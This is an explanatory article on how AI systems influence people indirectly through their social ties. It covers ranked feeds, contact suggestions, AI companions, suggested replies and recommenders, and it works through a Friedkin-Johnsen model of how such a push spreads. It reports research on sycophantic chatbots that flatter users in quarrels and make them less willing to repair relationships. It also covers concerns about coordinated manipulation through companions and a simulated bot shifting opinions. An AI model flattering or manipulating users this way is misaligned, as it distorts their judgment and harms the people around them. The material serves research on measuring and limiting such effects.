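# How AI systems influence people through their social ties, and how to detect, measure and limit it

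## What it means to influence a person through other people

An AI system can change what a person believes, feels or does without addressing that person, by acting on the people around them. Suppose a social media service's ranked feed begins to show Ana more posts in favour of a local plan to close the town centre to cars. She comes to favour the plan and talks about it with her friend Ben. Ben then discusses it with his sister Carla, who becomes less opposed to it. Carla has no account on the service, and if asked what changed her mind, she would truthfully say it was her brother.

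A *social tie* is a lasting relation between two people along which information or behaviour can pass, such as friendship, kinship or following someone online. People and their ties together make up a *network*. The *focal person* is the one whose change needs explaining, here Carla, and a *peer* is anyone who has a tie to the focal person, here Ben. A person's *state* is the belief, mood or behaviour in question: Carla's opinion of the plan, perhaps, or how often she drives into town. Distance in a network is a count of ties, so Ben stands at one degree of separation from Carla and Ana at two. Ties can also run one way. When Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, mapped the friendships of people in a long-running heart study, they gave each friendship a direction, because someone can name a friend who does not name them back. (They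 call the focal person the "ego" and the peer the "alter", terms common in this literature.)

### Defining indirect influence

The claim that the feed influenced Carla goes beyond the fact that she softened, because it is also about what would have happened without that influence. *Indirect influence* is the part of her change that would not have happened if the system had not acted on Ana but Carla's own contact with the system had stayed the same.

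In symbols, let Y(a, c) be Carla's support for the plan when the system treats Ana in way a and Carla in way c. Let a = 1 be the tilted feed, a = 0 the feed Ana would otherwise have seen, and c = 0 no contact at all. The indirect influence on Carla is then

Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0).

Suppose Ana's support rose from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale, but would have risen to 5.6 anyway because the local paper ran a series on air quality. The indirect influence is 0.4 (6 minus 5.6), not 1. *Direct influence* is the change that comes from a person's own contact with the system. To find it, we keep Ana's feed the same and vary c instead.

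Statisticians arrived at the same contrast from the study of vaccines, housing vouchers and classrooms. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, fix one person's own treatment and compare that person's expected outcome under two different sets of treatments for everyone else. They call the difference a spillover effect, and note that many writers call it the indirect effect. (In another branch of statistics, mediation analysis, "indirect effect" means an effect that passes through some intermediate variable, which need not involve a second person at all.)

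Their version shows that the comparison needs a stated alternative. "Undoing" the tilt in Ana's feed could mean showing her posts in chronological order, going back to last year's ranking, or giving her no feed, and the answer may differ for each. Their version also extends easily from one Ana to many. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* defines the contrast by coverage. For a participant who did not receive the programme, it compares the average outcome when a small share of the surrounding group received the programme with the average when a large share did. For Carla, that would mean comparing a town where one in ten of her acquaintances has the tilted feed with a town where half do.

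Influence through other people is hard to measure mainly because only one of these worlds ever happens. Standard causal analysis gives each person two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and treats the unobserved one as missing data. It also assumes that other people's treatments make no difference. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) explain in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* that without this assumption, a person has a potential outcome for every possible assignment of treatments across the whole population, or 2^N outcomes for N people. That makes eight each for Ana, Ben and Carla, and more than a trillion each for a group of forty. That is too many to estimate separately, so every study of indirect influence has to assume something about whose treatment can affect whom.

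### What falls outside the definition

Mass persuasion can be entirely direct, even when it reaches many people. If a campaign sends the same advertisement to Ana, Ben and Carla, and each of them changes their mind on reading it, the total effect would be the same if the three had never met. In practice, people talk about advertisements, so most campaigns also have some indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects are separate quantities, and a study that reports only their sum does not show how large either one is.

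Paid endorsement is harder to distinguish, because it does go through a person whom the audience may know and trust. But the endorser has agreed to deliver a message that the sponsor chose and paid for, and the endorser's own opinion need not change. Ana has agreed to nothing, and she tells Ben what she sincerely thinks. Word-of-mouth marketing can fall between these cases, as when a customer who likes a product also gets a discount for recommending it. Valente (2012), in *Network Interventions*, describes campaigns that encourage customers to recommend products to friends and family, and whose success depends partly on the incentives those customers have to recruit others.

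In ordinary spread, opinions pass between friends without any system steering them, as they did long before software ranked anything. If Ana had picked up her view from a leaflet, the ties and the dinner conversation would have been the same, but the feed would have had no share in Carla's change. More often, ordinary spread and the feed's influence mix. If Ana was already moving towards supporting the plan and the feed sped this up, only the extra change it caused counts as the feed's influence.

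The definition does not require intent. Valente, by contrast, defines a *network intervention* as a purposeful effort to use social networks, or data about them, to change behaviour or improve performance, and warns that such efforts are never impartial because they follow the goals of whoever starts them. A feed built to hold attention is meant to keep Ana on the service. If one-sided posts keep her scrolling, the shift in Carla's opinion is a by-product, but the lack of intent does not make it any smaller.

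Influence through other people does not require a message. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on groups that mix people with software, including work on coordination problems, where members must fit their choices to one another's. Bots that behaved a little randomly and held central positions in the network helped such groups reach a solution sooner. Unresolvable conflicts became rarer between the bots and their human neighbours, and also among the humans, even when the players knew that machines were taking part. The bots had no opinion to pass on, but by keeping the group from getting stuck, they also helped people who never dealt with a bot.

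### Peer effects, contagion and things that look like them

A *peer effect* is any change in a person caused by a peer's state or behaviour. For example, Ana's new enthusiasm for a plan might irritate Ben so much that he turns against it. *Contagion* is a peer effect in which the person takes on the peer's state, as when Ben comes to favour the plan because Ana does.

Which word fits can depend on what one measures. In *Social Contagion Theory*, a later review of their work, Christakis and Fowler imagine a person who takes up jogging and so prompts a friend to start swimming or eat less. Weight loss has then spread between them, even though jogging has not. They also raise the possibility of "carriers", who pass on a trait without showing it. Someone whose friend gains weight may become more tolerant of weight gain and stop urging other friends to slim, while their own weight stays the same.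 Ben could be a carrier too if he repeated Ana's best argument to Carla as a curiosity and changed her mind while remaining unpersuaded himself. An investigator who looked only for people whose opinions had changed would overlook Ben, and might wrongly conclude that Ana had not influenced Carla through him.

*Spillover* is the effect that treating some people has on others who were not treated. For example, a school teaches half its pupils to check sources, and their friends in the other half start checking too. Bhadra and Schweinberger use the word more narrowly. In their running example, an advertiser shows teenagers designer clothes on social media. If a teenager forwards the advertisement to a friend, the effect on the friend counts as spillover. If the teenager buys the clothes, and a friend who doesn't know about the advertisement sees and admires them, the effect counts as contagion.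 Both are spillover in the wider sense, which is more useful for Carla's case.

Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment in an experiment changes another person's outcome. Ogburn and VanderWeele add a mechanism that the clothing example lacks, in which the treatment places people in groups whose members then affect one another. A service that recommends Ben's cycling club to a dozen campaigners has changed who he spends time with, even if his own feed is unchanged.

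*Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other, as when keen cyclists befriend other cyclists. It can be mistaken for contagion. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two college students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes for the same reason. Anyone who saw only the friendship and the weight changes might think that one student had influenced the other. A shared environment can also be mistaken for contagion. If Ben and Carla both read the newspaper's series on air quality, their opinions may change in similar ways even if they never speak to each other.

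Contagions also differ in how much contact they need. A *simple contagion* can pass on a single exposure, as flu can from one infected colleague. A *complex contagion* needs reinforcement from several peers, as when a doctor adopts a new technique only after seeing several colleagues use it. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Complex Contagions*, expect anything costly, difficult or unfamiliar to be a complex contagion, for several reasons. Some things are more valuable when more people use them. A fax machine is useless to its only owner, and repeated recommendations from one enthusiastic owner do little to change that. Other things put reputations at risk, so company boards wait to adopt a new management practice until they have seen it at several peer firms. The difference between simple and complex contagions helps explain why HIV spread quickly through networks of casual ties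 while measures to prevent it did not spread quickly through the same networks.

If opinions about the car ban spread by simple contagion, one conversation with Ben may be enough to change Carla's mind. If they spread by complex contagion, Ben can raise the subject every Sunday without persuading her, while a feed that has also swayed two of her neighbours and a colleague may change her mind quite easily. A system's influence on a person therefore depends on how many of their peers it reaches, as well as how strongly it influences each one.

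### Where the idea comes from

Well before recommender systems became common, people were deliberately using social ties to improve health or run organisations better. Valente sorts their methods into four kinds, according to what the planner does with the network.

The simplest approach is to choose *individuals*. Planners ask members of a community to nominate the people they look to, then enlist the most-named 10 to 15 per cent as opinion leaders. Valente counts at least 20 such published studies, most of them randomised trials that aimed to get doctors to adopt evidence-based practices. A *seed* is a person chosen to receive an intervention in the hope that it spreads from them. Opinion leaders have a stake in the status quo, so Valente suggests that someone who bridges two groups may be a better seed when the change is controversial.

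*Segmentation* means choosing whole groups and changing them together, which suits changes such as a new office procedure that is useless until everyone follows it. *Induction* stimulates interaction along existing ties without changing them. Examples include word-of-mouth campaigns and recruitment chains in which each participant brings in acquaintances. In one such study, a single participant's chain grew to more than 100 recruits. *Alteration* changes the network itself. Alcoholics Anonymous adds new people to a drinker's circle, and teachers reshuffle classrooms to mix pupils of different ability. In a consulting firm, an intervention built links between two subgroups that did not talk to each other. Valente thinks alteration is probably harder than working with existing ties, because people form their networks for many different reasons.

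Many of the early projects involved a classroom of about 30 people or an organisation of about 100. The hope that effects might spread much further owes much to Christakis and Fowler. Their 2007 study reconstructed the ties among 12,067 people in the Framingham Heart Study, which began in a Massachusetts town in 1948, from administrative sheets on which staff had noted participants' relatives and close friends. They compared the real network with simulated ones that had the same ties and the same number of obese people, but with obesity assigned at random. People with a direct tie to an obese person had a risk of obesity about 45 per cent higher in the real network than in the simulated ones. The excess was about 20 per cent at two degrees of separation and about 10 per cent at three, and it disappeared at four. They named this pattern the "three degrees of influence rule" in their 2009 book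 *Connected*. If it held for opinions about cars, Ana's change of mind could reach Ben, then Carla, and then a friend of Carla's whom Ana will never meet.

Other researchers have disputed the evidence for this claim. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) argued in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that data of this kind cannot separate contagion from homophily without strong assumptions. The percentages show only that obese people clustered together in the network, out to three steps. Christakis and Fowler acknowledge this in their later review, calling the phrase "evocative, not definitive". The distance also varied in their own results. They found clustering to two degrees for divorce and to four for sleep and drug use, and no sign of spread for some things, such as going for health screening. They offer two explanations for a limit around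 three degrees. An effect may shrink until a study of ordinary size can no longer detect it. Ties also break when people move, divorce or fall out, and a chain of three ties is broken if any one of them is.

Laboratory experiments have not settled how many degrees influence spreads either. Christakis and Fowler reported that cooperation spread to three degrees in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* found no positive contagion when players kept the same neighbours throughout. The two findings are hard to compare because the earlier experiment reshuffled groups after every round, so "distance" was partly a link between a player's own present and past. More recent work on teenage smoking supports the original claim, finding that influence fades with distance and ends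 after about three degrees. Add Health's *Peer Influence on Smoking Behaviors Across Social Networks* (2026) describes simulations by Wang and colleagues, who used friendship data from two American high schools to trace how an anti-smoking programme's effect weakens with distance from the targeted students, and how this depends on the shape of the network and which students are targeted. Such simulations can compare programmes that no school would run side by side, but their accuracy is limited by the estimate of friend-to-friend influence they use.

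## The routes from a system to a person through others

An investigator who suspects that a feed influenced Carla usually has little to go on. Carla has softened towards the plan, and a service she does not use has changed its ranking. Before collecting any data, it helps to write down the suspected route as a chain, with an arrow for every step at which something has to happen:

*tilted feed → Ana's opinion → what Ana tells Ben → what Ben tells Carla → Carla's opinion*

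Each arrow is a separate claim that could be false. Ana might change her mind and never mention it, or Ben might listen to her but not raise the subject with Carla. So for each arrow the investigator notes what should change, who could have observed the change, and what else could have caused it. A change in Ana's opinion may show in her posts, but the newspaper's series on air quality could also have caused it. Ana and Ben's text messages would record what she told him, but if they talked over dinner, the investigator would have to rely on their memories.

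The chain also requires events to happen in a certain order. Ana has to change before Ben hears about it, and Ben has to speak before Carla softens. If Carla softened in March and the ranking changed in April, this route can't explain why she softened, whatever statistical method is used.

Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, because it assumes that the step never happens. If Carla has an account after all, the drawing needs an arrow for direct influence from the feed to her. If she reads the same newspaper as Ben, it needs arrows from the newspaper to both of them. Writing out the chain helps prevent the mistake of measuring one arrow and drawing a conclusion about all of them, which is a risk here because most of the experiments described below measured only one or two arrows.

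A system can reach a person through other people by at least five routes. One service can use several at once, for example by ranking posts, recommending contacts and suggesting replies.

### Choosing which peers' posts people see

Friends usually post more than anyone has time to read, so a ranked feed shows a selection. That selection can make Ana's friends seem more cheerful, or keener on the car ban, than they are, even if every post appears exactly as they wrote it.

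*ranking → which friends' posts Ana sees → Ana's mood or opinion → what Ana posts or says → Ben*

The best-known test of this route took place on Facebook from 11 to 18 January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments on 689,003 people who used the site in English. One experiment hid some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word from the feed, and the other hid some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time a person viewed the feed, depending on that person's user ID. The hidden posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and private messages arrived as usual. Because positive words appeared in 46.8 per cent of posts and negative words in only 22.4 per cent, each experiment had its own control group,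 which lost a matching share of posts at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in the participants' own updates. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation), ranged from 0.001 to 0.02.

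These effects are very small. A fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every thousand. The people who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so at that rate the average person would take about five weeks to write one fewer positive word. Kramer and colleagues reply that small effects add up, and that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That total matters when studying the whole population, but it does little to explain a change in one person.

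The experiment changed Ana's chance of reading about her friends' moods, but it did not change the moods themselves. The result is therefore a direct influence of the system on Ana, using her friends' posts as material, although the study's title refers to contagion. To show contagion, an experiment would have to change a friend's mood and test whether Ana's followed.

There is something to be said for the contagion reading all the same. If hiding cheerful posts makes Ana write less cheerfully, then seeing them would presumably have made her write more cheerfully, and friends' posts are one way that moods could travel. But people can write a cheerful post in a bad mood, and Ana may also match the tone around her without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues point out that mimicry alone cannot explain why seeing fewer negative posts led people to use more positive words. Tact might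 explain it, though, since people may hold back good news when their friends seem to be struggling and share it more freely when they do not. The study counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. Nor did it follow Ana's posts onwards to see whether they changed Ben. (It also led to a dispute over consent, and the journal's editor, Inder Verma, published an expression of concern.)

Rainfall can help trace that later step. If it rains in Ana's city but not in Ben's, and the posts of both change, the rain has probably affected Ben through people like Ana. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to data from millions of Facebook users. Rainfall changed the emotional content of people's status messages and those of their friends in other cities where it was dry. This is much better evidence that expressed emotion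 passes from person to person, although the initial change came from the weather rather than a ranking algorithm.

Ordinary platform data can suggest influence through this route without establishing it. In *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026) studied about 290,000 users of the Russian network VKontakte in one Siberian region and more than 19,000 likes on 308 local news posts. People were more likely to like a post if friends of their friends had liked it, even when none of their own friends had. The association disappeared when the likes came from people three steps away. The best single predictor was the highest number of people who had liked the post among any one friend's friends.

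Kozitsin and Proskurnikov suspect that the ranking is partly responsible, because it can show people posts that are popular two steps away. But a post with many likes among friends of friends also tends to have many likes overall, so the feed may simply favour popular posts. The researchers could not see what anyone's feed had displayed. Anyone who has only likes and lists of friends will have the same problem. The most useful extra evidence would be a log of the posts each person saw.

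### Creating ties

Many services suggest people to connect with. If Ana accepts a suggestion to connect with Dev, anything Dev says, knows or does can reach her from then on, even if the system does nothing more.

*suggestion → tie between Ana and Dev → what Dev knows, says or does → Ana*

The evidence for this route is unusually good because LinkedIn, the professional network, ran large randomised experiments on its "People You May Know" feature. The feature combines predictions of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will interact afterwards. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of the feature. Some versions led members to form more *weak ties*, which are ties to people they share few contacts with or rarely message, and others led them to form more strong ties. The two rounds covered more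 than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties.

The analysis measured whether people got jobs through these ties. Suppose Ana connects with Dev, who works at a firm, and at least a year later she reports working there. The analysis counted that as a job gained through the tie if Dev had joined the firm at least a year before Ana. LinkedIn had left its job recommendations as they were, so the altered suggestions could affect Ana's career only by changing whom she knew.

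In the experiments, weaker ties led to more jobs, although ordinary, non-experimental data had suggested that stronger ties did. When tie strength was measured by shared contacts, moderately weak ties helped most, and beyond about ten contacts in common, further overlap made a job less likely. When it was measured by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. The experimental estimates used only the differences in ties caused by random assignment, which removed the effect of ambition, sociability and anything else that shapes both a person's network and their career.

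Members chose which suggestions to act on, so the estimates describe only people who do act on them. A shared employer is only a sign that Dev might have mentioned a vacancy, since nobody observed him doing so. Jobs are also a favourable case, because news of a vacancy can spread as a simple contagion, while support for a car ban may be a complex one.

Komander, Cerquides and colleagues (2025) used simulations to explore that difference in *Modeling Link Recommendations as a Network Growth Mechanism*. Their artificial network grows in three ways: well-connected people attract more ties, friends of friends become friends, and people choose others like themselves. They then added various recommenders and let contagions spread. Most recommenders had only a modest effect on simple contagion. Complex contagion was very sensitive to recommenders that favoured similar people or people in the same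 cluster. It spread well when recommendations were moderately strong, but its spread fell sharply when they were excessive.

A plausible explanation is that introducing Ana to her friends' friends gives her more peers who know each other and can reinforce the same message. If the recommender does little else, ties concentrate within clusters, and too few connect one cluster to another for the message to spread between them. Simulations of friend-of-friend recommendation also suggest that the effect can persist after a service stops making suggestions, because the ties it created still influence which ties people form on their own. An audit of current suggestions alone would miss this.

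### Taking part as an account or companion

A system can also be a party to a relationship. For example, an AI companion might talk to Ana every evening. Ben, who has never used one, would feel the effects only through how Ana treats him.

*companion → Ana's view of a quarrel → how Ana treats Ben → Ben*

The case that this route matters for society so far rests on argument. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) make it in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a paper they call speculative. They count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designers intended. They argue that as a larger share of people's relationships are with such systems, more of the influence that travels through social networks will start with AI. People would then feel the influence of other people's companions as well as their own.

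Knox and colleagues expect several harms from this. Social norms could become harder to change, and people might hear less about the suffering of others. Many similar companions could push their users towards the same average tastes, while agreeable companions could encourage each user's eccentricities. Knox and colleagues doubt that these two effects would cancel out. They also warn that whoever controls the companions could use them for coordinated manipulation. This last concern seems the most distinctive, because an update to one model could change the advice of a thousand companions on the same day, which would not happen with a thousand human friends.

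Experiments provide evidence for the first part of the chain. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, across 11 models then in use, AI endorsed the actions of people asking for advice 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most human judges thought the narrator was in the wrong, then read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the judges. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot over eight rounds.

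Flattering replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. That willingness was 28 per cent lower in imagined quarrels and 10 per cent lower in real ones, where the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect.

What matters most to Ben is whether Ana then apologised. Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions, shortly after the conversation, and did not contact the other person in any quarrel. People do not always act on their intentions, and Ben might have forgiven Ana without an apology. A study of the whole route would recruit both of them, randomly vary the advice Ana receives, and ask Ben about the relationship some weeks later.

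When artificial accounts join a group conversation, researchers can measure more of their influence because everyone's words are recorded. In an experiment reported in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), adding AI participants to discussions meant that far fewer human contributions went unanswered and that the humans expressed a broader range of ideas. Generic AI participants mostly asked people questions, while those with an assigned persona told personal stories, and humans in the persona groups talked relatively more with one another. So an artificial account can change how people in a group talk to each other, as well as what they hear from the account.

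A machine can have such an effect without taking part. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people behave. If Ben starts to wonder whether the strangers in a local forum are machines, he may stop trusting the real people there.

### Changing what people write to each other

Email and messaging services offer ready-made replies, and writing assistants draft whole messages. If Ana picks a suggested reply and sends it to Ben, he reads it as her own words.

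*suggested reply → what Ana sends → how Ben sees Ana, and what he writes back*

Suggested replies are already an ordinary part of communication. In 2017, they made up 12 per cent of the messages people sent through Gmail. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how these suggestions affect the recipient. They asked 219 pairs of strangers to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes. Each person was separately assigned at random to have Google's suggested replies or not, and nobody knew whether their partner had them or which messages were suggestions. This design suits the study of indirect influence because the app could change what one person sent while their partner's version stayed the same.

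People took about one message in seven from the suggestions. The more Ana used them, the more cooperative Ben found her and the closer he felt to her. Ben's messages became more positive too, even when the analysis excluded suggestions he had used, so the system had changed his own words through Ana's.

But the more Ben *thought* Ana was using suggested replies, the less cooperative and more domineering he judged her to be. People were poor at telling who was using them (the correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22), so some partners lost goodwill over suggestions they had never sent. The link between suspicion and judgment is only a correlation, though, and people who already disliked their partner may have been quicker to suspect them of using suggestions.

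A second experiment gave each of 291 pairs Google's suggested replies, positive ones, negative ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions had a more negative tone than those with positive ones or Google's. But when Hohenstein and colleagues removed the suggested messages from the record, the groups hardly differed, so the suggestions had changed the tone mostly through their own wording. The evidence that Ben's own words changed therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, where it was modest (p = 0.031). That experiment's estimate compares a partner who sends only suggested replies with one who sends none, so the shift at the actual rate of use was much smaller.

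Newer tools do more than offer a short reply. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five. Some groups had no AI help, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested ways to open a conversation, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. All four tools made comments longer and led to more "dislike" reactions. People in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation openers rated the comments they saw as less informative and of lower quality.

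Møller and colleagues also report that the tools made later conversation worse even among people who did not use them, which would be a spillover as defined in the previous section. The study's design makes this hard to establish, because everyone in a group had access to the same tool. The people who did not use it had chosen not to, and they may have differed from the others to begin with. Giving the tool to only two or three randomly chosen members of each group would have tested this better.

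Such a tool could tilt a debate without favouring either side. People who used the suggested replies were offered one of each kind, and they picked the agreeing one 48.6 per cent of the time and the disagreeing one 21.4 per cent. In the political discussion, on universal basic income, they picked the agreeing one 51.3 per cent of the time. Some of them would have agreed anyway. But if some people accept an easy way to agree when they would otherwise have written an objection, Ben will meet less opposition than his friends feel.

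Other assistants do favor one side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people write with an "opinionated" assistant that offers suggestions at the cursor, and uses logs from 1,291 writing sessions to trace how those suggestions carry into the finished text. It also cites earlier evidence that writers often don't notice this influence, which makes the route hard to uncover through interviews. Ana would sincerely tell the investigator that the message was her own idea, and Ben would say that he got it from Ana.

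### Learning from some people and predicting for others

Recommender systems predict what a person will engage with partly from what other people have engaged with. The behaviour of a few accounts can therefore change what people with no social tie to them see.

*a few accounts' behaviour → what the recommender learns → what everyone else sees → their opinions*

Unlike in the earlier example, Carla uses the system here, so part of the effect reaches her through her own feed. The influence is still indirect because it starts with other people's clicks. Suppose the feed first gets Ana and her fellow campaigners to click on posts about the car ban. Those clicks train the recommender to predict that people in the town will like such posts, and it starts showing them to Carla, whose own behaviour has not changed. If Carla's clicks then help to train the next round of predictions, the route becomes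 a prediction loop.

In *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated this with 100 artificial agents and one bot. Each agent has a private opinion between 0 and 1 and posts a noisy version of it. The bot's opinion never changes. At every step, the agents see a feed of other agents' posts, and an agent's chance of engaging with a post equals the distance between the post and its own opinion. An agent at 0.4 has a 10% chance of engaging with a post at 0.5 and a 40% chance of engaging with one at 0.8. Agents who engage update their opinions by a version of Bayes' rule, becoming more certain when the post agrees with them and less certain when it disagrees.

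The feed comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns from past engagement how far a post should be from an agent's opinion. The feed is random for the first ten steps so that the model has data to learn from. Pescetelli and colleagues ran the simulation with and without the bot, using the same random numbers both times, so they could compare each agent with itself when only the bot's presence differed, which no study of real people can do.

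The bot moved the average opinion by about 5 per cent. Only two or three agents engaged with its posts at any one step, but by the end nearly all the agents held different opinions from those they held in the simulation without the bot. The size of the individual shifts is less clear, because the chapter gives a range of 33 to 48 percentage points in one place and 2 to 48 in another. The first range is compatible with such a small average shift only if agents moved in opposite directions.

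The simulation also doesn't isolate this route. The bot had no ties to the agents, but the recommender could still put the bot's posts in their feeds. Some agents changed because they read the bot's posts, some because they read other agents who had read them, and perhaps some because the bot's behaviour had altered what the recommender learned. The reported shift combines all three effects. An experiment could isolate the third by training the recommender on the bot's behaviour without showing anyone the bot's posts.

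The results also depend heavily on the rule that agents prefer posts far from their own opinions, which gives a bot with an unusual opinion an advantage. Pescetelli and colleagues tried a version in which agents preferred posts close to their own opinions, and they acknowledge that the results may be sensitive to this choice. They expect some similar effect in any recommender that extrapolates from one user to another. That is reasonable, but a commercial service learns from millions of accounts, and a simulation with one bot among a hundred agents provides little evidence of how many accounts it would take to shift such a service noticeably.

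### What each route leaves behind

Two of the routes may leave little or no record on any platform when the effect reaches the last person. For example, the user of an AI companion quarrels with someone in the kitchen, or a reader of the feed talks to a sister who has no account. The table lists what an investigator could look for in each case.

| Route | Whom the system acts on | Whom the effect reaches | Trace it leaves | Data that would show it |
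|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which peers' posts people see | The reader of the feed | People the reader then talks to or posts for | A gap between what peers posted and what the reader saw, then a change in the reader's own posts | Logs of what each feed displayed and withheld, with later posts or survey answers from the reader's peers |
| Creating ties | The person who receives a suggestion | That person and the new contact, then the other people they know | New ties soon after suggestions, then changes that match the new contact's job, habits or views | Records of suggestions made and accepted, random variation in the suggestions, and dated outcomes for both people |
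| Taking part as an account or companion | The companion's user, or the group that an artificial account joins | The user's friends and family, or members who never addressed the account | A change in how people treat each other, often with no digital record | Reports from both people in a relationship, with the companion's behaviour varied at random, or full transcripts of group discussions |
| Changing what people write to each other | The writer | The reader of the message | Wording that matches the suggestions, and a change of tone in the reader's own replies | Logs of suggestions offered and used, messages from both sides, and random access to the tool for one side only |
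| Learning from some people and predicting for others | The accounts whose behaviour trains the recommender | Anyone who receives its predictions, including strangers | New recommendations for people whose own behaviour has not changed | The recommendations that the same model makes when trained with and without the accounts in question |

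## Calculating how far a push can travel

The drawing of the route from the feed to Carla shows where an effect could pass, but not how much of it would reach her. A small mathematical model can give a rough estimate before anyone collects data. To build one, the investigator needs a list of who has ties to whom and a rule for how people respond to each other.

### Averaging opinions along the chain

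A common choice of rule is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has a starting opinion. In every round of conversation, they move to a position somewhere between that starting opinion and the average of what their peers currently think. Person *i*'s next opinion is

(1 − α) × (*i*'s starting opinion) + α × (average of the current opinions of *i*'s peers).

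The number α, the person's *peer susceptibility*, measures how strongly their opinion moves towards those of their peers. Someone with α = 0 ignores everyone else. If everyone has α = 1, the rule becomes the older DeGroot model, in which a connected group normally ends up agreeing. With values in between, people keep returning part of the way to their initial opinions, so disagreement can last.

The feed enters through the starting opinion. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, set this to

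(1 − β) × (*i*'s innate opinion) + β × (what the platform shows *i*).

The innate opinion is what the person would think without the platform or their peers. Their *platform susceptibility*, β, measures how strongly their opinion moves towards what the platform shows them.

Suppose opinions of the car ban run from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly in favour). Ana, Ben and Carla all have innate opinions of 0 and peer susceptibilities of 0.5. Ben's peers are Ana and Carla, and each of them has only Ben as a peer. The feed shows Ana only posts at 1, and her platform susceptibility is 0.4, so her starting opinion becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Ben and Carla start at 0.

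| Round of conversation | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Equilibrium | 0.233 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

In round 1, Ben averages Ana's 0.4 and Carla's 0 to get 0.2, then goes half of the way there, to 0.1. Carla does not move until round 2, because Ben had nothing to pass on before that. The numbers swing up and down by less each time and settle at an *equilibrium*, where another round would change nothing. There is a quicker way to find it. If A, B and C are the three final opinions, the rule requires that

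A = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × B = 0.2 + 0.5B

B = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (A + C)/2 = 0.25A + 0.25C

C = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × B = 0.5B.

Putting the expressions for A and C into the equation for B gives B = 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.5B) + 0.25 × 0.5B = 0.05 + 0.25B. So 0.75B = 0.05, which gives B = 0.067, A = 0.233 and C = 0.033.

If the feed had not moved Ana's starting opinion, all three opinions would have stayed at 0. The indirect influence on Carla is therefore 0.033, about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. This is one-twelfth of the 0.4 by which the feed moved Ana's starting opinion.

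That figure depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If all three had a peer susceptibility of 0.2, Carla would end at 0.007, and if they had 0.9, she would end at 0.085, about thirteen times as far. If Ben had eight more friends, who start at 0 and know only him, Ana would be one of his ten friends and Carla's shift would drop from 0.033 to 0.007. Because the rule only takes averages, halving the push on Ana halves the effect on everyone else.

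### Adding a prediction loop

So far the feed has shown Ana the same thing every day, however anyone responded. Now suppose Ben has an account as well, and the service tries only to match his taste. It predicts that his opinion will be whatever it was last time and shows him posts to fit. If his platform susceptibility is also 0.4, his starting opinion is now 0.4 times his last opinion, and his equation becomes

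B = 0.5 × 0.4 × (Ben's last opinion) + 0.25A + 0.25C.

The equations for Ana and Carla stay the same, so this simplifies to 0.75B = 0.05 + 0.2 × (Ben's last opinion). The service first observes Ben at 0.067. Each time it updates its prediction and everyone talks again, his opinion rises, first to 0.084, then 0.089, then 0.090. It stops changing when his new opinion equals his last one, so 0.75B = 0.05 + 0.2B. Solving this puts Ben at 0.091, which leaves Ana at 0.245 and Carla at 0.045.

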